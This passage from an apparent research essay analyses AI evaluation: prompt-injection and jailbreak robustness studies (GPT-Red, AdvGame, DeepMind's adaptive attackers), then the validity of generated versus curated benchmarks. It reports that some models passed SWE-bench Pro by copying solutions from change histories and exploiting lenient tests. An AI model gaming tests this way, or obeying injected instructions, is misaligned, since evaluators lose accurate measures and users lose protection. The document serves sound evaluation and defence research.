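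Training with GPT-Red seems to have made a large difference. GPT-5.6 did better than OpenAI's earlier models on every test. On one especially hard category of direct attacks, which arrive in a chat message, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. However, the two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### The gap in GPT-5.6's results

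The held-back sets show that GPT-5.6 is still vulnerable to prompt injection, even though it scores 100% on the human-written attacks. The human-written set has therefore saturated, because it can't distinguish GPT-5.6 from a model with no remaining weaknesses.

The human competitors wrote their attacks in 2025, against the models of the time, and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6, so the comparison on that model doesn't show that GPT-Red is a better attacker than people. A comparison with GPT-5.1 as the defender is fairer. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the human competitors there too, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

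The held-back results also do not estimate how often GPT-5.6 would fail in practice. One of the sets contains only the stronger half of the attacks, so it has the same selection bias as any test made of known failures. For example, if GPT-5.6 resisted 95% of the weaker half and 60% of the stronger half, it would resist 77.5% of the whole set. Real attackers also vary in skill, and companies add safeguards outside the model.

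Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors. Wallace and colleagues warn that wrong labels, ambiguous cases and noisy scoring prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of their tests. On the human-written set, a person inspected the only apparent failure and found that GPT-5.6 had resisted. Inspecting a random sample of failures on the held-back sets in the same way would show how far below 100% the model really is.

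The held-back sets differ from the training data in attack strength, tasks or the whole domain, and it would also help to vary these one at a time. Testing weak and strong attacks in both familiar and unfamiliar domains would show whether GPT-5.6 struggles mainly with stronger attacks or with new domains.

A deeper limit is that GPT-Red produced both the training attacks and the held-out ones. Holding out a domain keeps GPT-5.6 from learning that domain's tasks, but it can still learn patterns common to GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI also built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so the attacker and GPT-5.6 may share blind spots, as two copies of KataGo do. An attacker from another developer would be a stronger test.

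### How a defender does against its own training partner

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) discuss this circularity in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender together as separate models. Like Self-RedTeam, it concerns users who ask for harmful answers. The defender proved fairly robust against its own attacker, which they wrote "is expected" because the training aimed at that. They therefore also tested the defender against three published automatic attackers, PAIR, TAP and GCG. The table gives the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

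| Attacker | Original model | After AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |

The circularity did little harm in this case. Success rates fell by about 80% for AdvGame's own attacker and by as much or more for PAIR and TAP, which produce similar kinds of attack. They fell by only 59% for GCG, a different kind of attack that the training wasn't designed to cover. A result against the training partner can therefore indicate resistance to similar attackers fairly well but overstate resistance to different ones.

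A defender trained on fixed attacks can seem much safer in training than it is. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained one defender on a fixed collection of attacks, and it soon gave almost no harmful answers in training. But on a separate set of hard prompts, 51.4% of attacks still succeeded, down from 74.2% before training. The figure was 27.2% for a defender trained by self-play.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe. They define a safe answer as one that the scoring model rates as safe, and they don't prove that training reaches the equilibrium. A success rate of 27.2% suggests that their training didn't reach it.

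The grader can also make self-play results misleading. Paulus and colleagues normally had a language model compare two answers and choose the better one. When it scored each answer separately instead, the rewards for both attacker and defender looked higher during training. But on HarmBench, an outside set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1%, so choosing a defender by training rewards alone would have meant choosing the worse one. They think the separate scores were easier for the models to exploit.

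Even results from an outside attacker are hard to compare across studies. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also ran PAIR against the original Qwen2.5-7B, and it succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% in the other study. Both groups used the same public model and an attacker of the same name, so the difference must come from settings, test prompts, grading or chance. This difference is nearly as large as some of the improvements such studies report.

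### The attacker's strength and budget

In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the clearest evidence that robustness depends on the attacker. They used Gemini to write 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a task and the attacker tries to make it do something unrelated. The unwanted action is usually harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent books a tutoring session, so a model can't pass just by recognising danger. The test may make models look less safe than they are, since some might follow a harmless instruction but refuse a harmful one.

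Each attacker could query the defender up to 320 times per scenario. The defender resists a scenario only if every attempt fails. The table shows the share of scenarios that each of five defenders resisted.

| Defender | Attacker Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
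| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon either withstands every attack or fails a third of the time, depending on the attacker and the budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash's robustness falls from 76% to 10%. The defenders' ranking changes much less, so a weak attacker may be good enough to rank models that differ widely, but it can't show whether the best one is safe to use.

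A larger query budget would probably have lowered Gemini 4 Argon's resistance below 66%, because the strongest attacker's progress had not slowed. It succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios with its first 150 queries, and in 21 of the remaining 87 with the next 170.

Small differences in the table mean little because, with 100 scenarios, the margin of error is about 7 points at 87% and 9 points at 66%. Repeated measurements also vary. The paper reports 11% resistance in one comparison and 17% in another when Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks Gemini 3.6 Flash.

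Google and OpenAI used different attackers, and both found that a model's resistance to old human-written attacks does little to predict its resistance to an attacker that can adapt. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the human competition that OpenAI also used now succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time.

The headline figures for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon can't be compared with each other because the first counts attempts and the second counts scenarios. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, while 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon ended in at least one success. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 56%. The true figure would be lower, because some scenarios are much harder than others and so attempts aren't independent. But an average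 over attempts will always look better for the defender than a count of scenarios in which any attempt worked.

An outside researcher can't easily settle the matter by running one attacker on both models. Developers mostly keep their attackers private because others could misuse them, and Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that was open and reproducible. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual safeguards, it broke 2 of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark, while a version of their own attacker broke 6 with at most 25 queries per scenario. A test with the open attacker alone would have put the model's resistance at 97.5%.

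An independent institute with confidential access to several developers' attackers could run each attacker on the same scenarios with the same number of queries, and publish how each model's resistance falls as queries increase. The attackers would stay private, and the results would no longer depend on which company trained the attacker.

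## How generated sets compare with curated benchmarks, and what to do when there is none

Researchers usually check a generated test set against a curated benchmark of the same ability. They run a group of models on both and measure how closely the results match, which is called benchmark agreement.

Several statistics measure how closely a generated test set agrees with a curated benchmark. The Pearson correlation compares models' scores on the two tests and equals 1 if the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the models' rankings. Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order, so guessing would give 50%.

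### How well the results match

Yuan and colleagues tried to remove self-bias by correcting questions and pooling tests written by several models. They also checked whether this brought the results closer to those of human-made benchmarks. They generated questions with two methods, AttrPrompt and BenchMaker. In AttrPrompt, the model writing the test lists features such as topic and writes a question for a random combination of them. BenchMaker adds steps that correct answers and raise the difficulty. Averaged over both methods and three subjects, the Pearson correlation with the human-made benchmarks' results rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

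| Subject | BenchMaker, before | BenchMaker, after | AttrPrompt, before | AttrPrompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.786 | 0.939 | 0.618 | 0.864 |
| Language understanding | 0.682 | 0.834 | 0.584 | 0.773 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.648 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.776 |

With BenchMaker, pooling produced more than half of the gain in every subject. In mathematics, corrections to individual questions raised the correlation from 0.786 to 0.837, pooling raised it to 0.922, and unequal weights accounted for the rest of the gain. The comparison involved 16 models, seven of which had written the tests. Each correlation is an average over 1,000 random draws, each with at least eight models and at least three of the models that wrote tests.

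*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared generated sets with human rankings instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 tasks for each test and graded every answer from 1 to 6. For the English test, the prompt specified a random topic, difficulty, style, length and type of user, with nearly ten million possible combinations. The human ranking for translation came from professional translators in an annual competition. All other human rankings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better.

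The table shows how often each test ranked a pair of models in the same order as people did. Researchers can combine several curated benchmarks by averaging either a model's scores or its ranks, and the choice affects the result.

| Test | Models | Generated set | Curated benchmarks, by average score | Curated benchmarks, by average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 85.7% | 82.7% | 88.7% |
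| Chinese | 22 | 83.5% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| French | 12 | 84.8% | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| Korean | 13 | 84.6% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Questions about images | 12 | 86.4% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Translation | up to 7 per language pair | 79.0% | – | – |

(The published fractions imply the numbers of models for the four languages.)

Pombal and colleagues conclude that their generated sets outperform standard benchmarks. That holds in French, in Korean and for images, but in English and Chinese it holds only when the benchmarks' scores are averaged. The gaps are also small. In English, the generated set got 198 of 231 pairs right, and the curated benchmarks got 205 when combined by rank. In translation, standard scoring software applied to human-made texts got 81% to 83% of pairs right, slightly more than the generated set.

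Pombal and colleagues also gave the same judge ArenaHard, a set of 500 hard questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena. This test got 90.5% of the English pairs right, 11 more pairs than the generated set. The difference shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by having a model write the questions, though ArenaHard had an advantage because its questions came from the same website as the human ranking.

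### What a handful of models can establish

Correlations based on so few models are very uncertain. Suppose a single study of seven models finds a Pearson correlation of 0.655. The standard way to get a margin of error is to convert the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which is 0.784 here. With n models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.5 for seven models. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.94. The generated set could be almost as good as the curated one, or useless.

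With all 16 of the models Yuan and colleagues tested, a single correlation of 0.655 would have a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.87, and one of 0.833 would have an interval from 0.57 to 0.94. Their 1,000 random draws don't narrow these intervals, because every draw comes from the same 16 models. The improvement is more certain than either figure, because they tested the same models before and after, and the correlation rose in all six settings. But measuring a correlation of 0.655 to within 0.1 would take about 130 models, more than most researchers could test.

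The SKATE comparison covers even fewer models. Gould and colleagues compared SKATE's ratings with published scores on four benchmarks, and some models lacked scores on some of them. The intervals below are approximate because the formula is imprecise for groups this small.

| Benchmark | Models | Pearson correlation | 95% interval | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.74 | −0.18 to 0.97 | 0.92 |
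| GPQA Diamond | 5 | 0.87 | −0.05 to 0.99 | 0.90 |
| "BigBench Hard" | 5 | 0.55 | −0.65 to 0.96 | 0.30 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 5 | 0.18 | −0.83 to 0.92 | 0.58 |

Gould and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate to strong, but all four intervals include zero. They suggest that the correlation with *Humanity's Last Exam* is weak because every model scored low on it, which makes the order noisy, but this is only part of the explanation. Scores near 4% on 2,500 questions have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so noise could account for the order of the four models that scored between 3.3% and 4.0%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5.3%, which is probably a real lead, and it came third in SKATE.

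The 0.55 correlation for "BigBench Hard" comes entirely from one weak model, Claude Haiku 3, which scored 8.2% on that benchmark while the other four scored between 28.7% and 31.1%. Without Haiku 3, the correlation is about −0.07. Adding a few very weak models to a comparison can therefore easily produce a high correlation, because almost any test separates them from strong ones.

Gould and colleagues also leave unclear which benchmark they used. They call it "BigBench Hard", a set of reasoning puzzles, but cite the paper for BigCodeBench, which tests code writing. If the scores come from BigCodeBench, the weak agreement is more worrying, because SKATE's questions are also about code.

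All these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. Repeating them with today's best models would be hard on a saturated benchmark, because the models' scores would be nearly the same and would give little basis for checking a generated set's ranking.

### Agreement without the right ability

Even a precise, high correlation doesn't show that a generated set measures the intended ability. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so most tests produce similar rankings. Suppose scores on a law test and a poetry test each correlate at 0.9 with the models' general strength, and the tests have nothing else in common. The two sets of scores will still correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, close to the 0.833 that Yuan and colleagues reached.

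*Benchmark^2* (2026) found two benchmarks that rank models similarly even though they test different abilities. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit, while EQ-Bench tests its understanding of emotions. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so, ignoring ties, they put 90% of pairs of models in the same order. None of the generated sets from Pombal and colleagues agreed that well with people. High agreement between rankings is therefore not enough to show that one test can replace another.

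Researchers call the missing property construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, recommends defining the ability first, measuring only that ability, and analysing the models' errors. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two older ideas from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities.

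For a generated law test, this means checking that it agrees with a curated law test more than general strength would predict. If each test has a correlation of 0.9 with general strength and they have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, the correlation that remains after removing general strength is

(0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.47

If the two law tests had a correlation of 0.81 with each other, no partial correlation would remain. But with 16 models, the partial correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.79, so a comparison of that size couldn't show that the generated test has anything to do with law. Reading the tasks and the models' mistakes would probably be more informative.

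Agreement on ranking also doesn't show that the scores are right. If a generated set halves every model's score, the ranking and the correlation stay the same. Accurate scores matter most for safety, where people need to know how often a model fails. For example, GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection ranged from 100% to just over half depending on the test, yet each test could still rank it above its predecessors.

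### The faults of curated benchmarks

When a generated set and a curated benchmark disagree, the error may be in the curated benchmark. An earlier estimate on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page was that 25 to 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (5% to 10%) had errors. OpenAI's February 2026 audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each task, found errors in about 82 of the hard tasks alone. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

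In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't request. One task comes from a code change that fixed three problems, but its description covers only one.

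These faults make training exposure more damaging. A model that has memorized the original fix may reproduce the required name, while a model that programs better but never saw the fix will fail. OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Differences among the top-ranked models therefore partly reflected which ones had seen the answers.

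OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set of the same type, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

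If every broken task rejected correct solutions, no model could score above 73% by the first count or 66% by the second. The score of 80.3% means models were passing many tasks that reviewers considered broken. Some tests accept incomplete work, and some models cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

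The true share of broken tasks may be higher than 30%, because only the 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter received a full review. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are unlikely to reveal tests that accept wrong solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, checked 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.

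Such problems also occur outside coding. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems, such as leaks, wrong answers or ambiguity, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks with open-ended questions resisted saturation no better than those with multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks curated by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

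Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks, which keep their tasks secret, had saturated about as much as public ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But their sample included only four private benchmarks. If two of the four are saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated runs from about 7% to 93%. The conclusion is still plausible, because secrecy stops models from memorising answers but not from getting better at the task.

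The table sets the two kinds of test side by side.

| | Curated benchmarks | Generated sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $500 for ArenaHard and over $100,000 for GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions | About $5 to write the English test by Pombal and colleagues; under $500 for all of SKATE's experiments |
| Coverage | A source or list of topics that people chose, limited by what they could collect | Any subject the authors can write about, with a tendency towards familiar ideas |
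| Errors | At least 16% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% in SWE-bench Pro | 1.9% of problems excluded in MathDuels and 16.4% in LivingArena; about 12% wrong reference answers in the uncorrected mathematics tests by Yuan and colleagues |
| Exposure | High once the tasks are public, and sometimes before, if they come from public sources | Low when new, but the same as any other test after publication |
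| Lifespan | 29 of 60 highly saturated | Replaceable at any time, but a new set needs something to link its scores to the old ones |

The error rates come from different kinds of audit, so they don't show that generated sets have fewer errors. Engineers looked for every possible fault in SWE-bench Pro, while MathDuels checked only the problems on which models disagreed.

The $5 doesn't include checking, so the difference in cost is smaller than it looks. If an expert took 15 minutes per task at $100 an hour, checking 100 tasks would cost $2,500. That is still far less than $100,000, but it would be nearly all of the generated set's cost.

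### Carrying a method into a new field

When an ability has no benchmark, researchers cannot measure how well a generated test set agrees with one. The evidence for generated sets is therefore weakest in the cases where they would be most useful.

When a task has no benchmark, researchers usually validate the method rather than the generated set. They show that the method works in mathematics or general chat, where benchmarks exist, and then use it on the new task. Pombal and colleagues present their method this way, as suitable for specialised or new tasks. Across their six tasks, pairwise accuracy averaged 84.0%, and if a seventh task resembled these, its accuracy would probably fall between about 77% and 91%.

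Fields without a benchmark are unlikely to resemble those with one. Often a field has no benchmark because experts disagree about what makes a good answer, checking answers takes too long, or nobody has defined the ability to be tested. Each of these problems also makes it harder for a model to write a good test. For example, a method that gets its answers by running code will work for arithmetic but not for grief counselling.

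The choice of models may not carry over to a new field either. Pombal and colleagues tried seven models to write and to judge the English test, and pairwise accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 85.3% depending on the combination. The best choice also changed with the language. In Korean, for instance, Qwen models did especially well, while Llama lagged behind. Researchers can use the human rankings in English and Korean to find which combination works. In a new field with no such ranking, they would have to guess, and a bad guess could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

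Generated mathematics tests may also agree with curated ones partly because the author models have learned from existing benchmarks what a good mathematics test looks like. Their training data probably includes thousands of problems like those in MATH, along with discussions of them. A model writing the first test of an ability has no such examples to follow.

Validation in one field is most convincing for another when the two differ in only a few known ways. A method that works for questions about French and German contract law will probably work for Italian contract law if the authors know Italian law equally well and the answers can be checked against the same kind of source. Judging whether a lawyer gave tactful advice involves a different standard for what counts as a right answer, so validation on contract law would be weak evidence that the method works there.

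Researchers can also test whether agreement with benchmarks carries over to new fields. They would choose several fields that have benchmarks, hide the benchmarks, fix the question-writing models, judge and prompts in advance, and generate a test for each field. They would then measure how well the generated tests agree with the benchmarks. The fields should include some with subjective answers and some where the question-writing models are weak. If agreement drops sharply in those, researchers shouldn't use the method in a new field of that kind without much more checking.

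### Checks that need no benchmark

Four checks remain possible without a benchmark. They detect different problems, so passing one is little reason to skip the others.

#### Expert inspection

Experts can inspect a random sample of the tasks. They should attempt each task before seeing the reference answer, so that they don't accept a plausible but wrong answer. Suppose they inspect 100 tasks and find 4 faulty ones. The 95% interval for the fault rate of the whole set is then about 1% to 10%, or 5 to 50 faulty tasks in a set of 500. Inspecting 400 tasks and finding 16 faulty would narrow the interval to about 2% to 6%. Finding no faulty tasks in a sample of 100 would still be compatible with a fault rate of about 3%.

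These intervals assume that the experts notice every fault. SWE-bench Verified suggests they don't, since its three reviewers per task let at least 16% through. If the experts catch 60% of faults, finding 4 in 100 implies a true rate of nearly 7%.

Even a low fault rate can make a ranking wrong if the faults are concentrated in the few tasks that separate the models. For example, models A and B might attempt 500 tasks, 20 of which (4%) have wrong reference answers, and B makes many of the same mistakes as the tasks' author.

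| Kind of task | Number | Passed by A | Passed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models pass | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Both models fail | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound tasks that separate them | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Faulty tasks that separate them | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 500 | 418 | 422 |

B wins by 422 to 418, although A did better on the tasks that weren't faulty. Half of the tasks that decide the ranking are faulty, but a random sample of 100 tasks would contain only about four faulty ones, and a report of "4% errors" would sound reassuring.

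This worry is realistic because faulty tasks make up a growing share of a model's failures as it improves. The remedy is to inspect the discriminating tasks separately. The example has only 40, so experts could check them all. They should do this without knowing which model passed which task, and they should check the tasks each model passed as well as those it failed. Otherwise a developer could remove only the faulty tasks that hurt its own model.

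The random sample is still needed to estimate how far faults distort the scores themselves. It can also reveal tasks that every model passes for the wrong reason. A second AI verifier can't replace either inspection, because it may miss the same faults as the first.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Generated sets need the same audit trail. In the example, a second score on the 480 sound tasks would put A ahead of B, 86.0% to 84.8%.

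#### A small human-written set

Neither inspecting the generated tasks nor running automatic checks for variety can show what the set is missing. For that, experts can write a small anchor set of their own, perhaps 50 tasks, before they see any of the generated ones. They then look for a generated task that tests the same thing as each of theirs. If 10 of the 50 have no counterpart, the generated set probably misses between 10% and 34% of what these experts consider important.

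The models should also attempt the anchor set, but their scores on it will be noisy. A 70% pass rate on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, even a perfect generated set would correlate with the anchor scores at only about 0.78 because of this noise alone. A correlation of 0.7 would be a good result, while a value near zero across a fairly large group of models would suggest that something is wrong.

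The anchor set is most useful for detecting large differences between scores on the generated tasks and scores on the experts' tasks. If a model scores 85% on the generated tasks and 50% on the experts' tasks, while other models score about the same on both, researchers should find out why before publishing a ranking. The anchor set should stay private, because a leak would spoil the only human-made comparison available.

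#### Leaving out one author or verifier

Researchers can check a ranking by recalculating it with each model's tasks left out in turn, and again with a different verifier or judge. This takes little extra work, because the models have already answered the questions. If model A leads model B on the full set but falls behind without the tasks model C wrote, the lead depends on C's tasks, and A and B should share a rank. If C belongs to the same family as A, self-bias is a likely cause.

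Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence that comparing authors in this way is informative. Their method gives more weight to authors whose tests agree with the pool. Across the seven authors, the weights had a correlation of 0.965 with each test's agreement with the human-made benchmark, which the method never used, so tests that agreed less with the pool also tended to agree less with the benchmark.

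The same comparison needs more than a few models writing tests. Yuan and colleagues checked how well the weights identified models with strong self-bias, and found a correlation of 0.948 with seven models but only 0.453 with three. With three models, one unusual test strongly affects the pool used to detect it.

A ranking that stays the same when any one author is left out can still be wrong, because every author may misunderstand the ability being tested or share the same false belief. Replacing a verifier with a person for a few dozen tasks would be a stronger check than replacing it with another model.

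#### Predicting real use

The most direct way to check a generated test is to see whether it predicts how models do in later work. Suppose model A scores 10 points higher than model B on a generated test of handling insurance complaints. Before using either model, the researchers write down their predictions, for example that A will resolve 80% of complaints and B 70%. The insurer then assigns real complaints to the two models at random, and staff who don't know which model handled a case decide whether it was resolved properly.

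Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 290 complaints per model, and halving the difference roughly quadruples that number. Comparing only two models is also weak evidence that the test works, because a useless test would rank them correctly half the time. Correctly predicting the results of several models, and of the same models on different kinds of complaint, would be stronger evidence.

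Real use doesn't always provide a clear measure of success. Customers may prefer a friendly answer to a correct one, and votes on Chatbot Arena have a similar weakness. Pombal and colleagues call the link between benchmark results and practical usefulness an open question, and it is open for curated benchmarks too.

For rare and serious failures, waiting for real cases is too slow and too dangerous. If a model leaks private data once in 10,000 tasks, an insurer would need to observe about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. Researchers can instead run a generated test on the older models involved in past incidents and check whether it would have predicted them, using only tasks written without knowledge of what went wrong.
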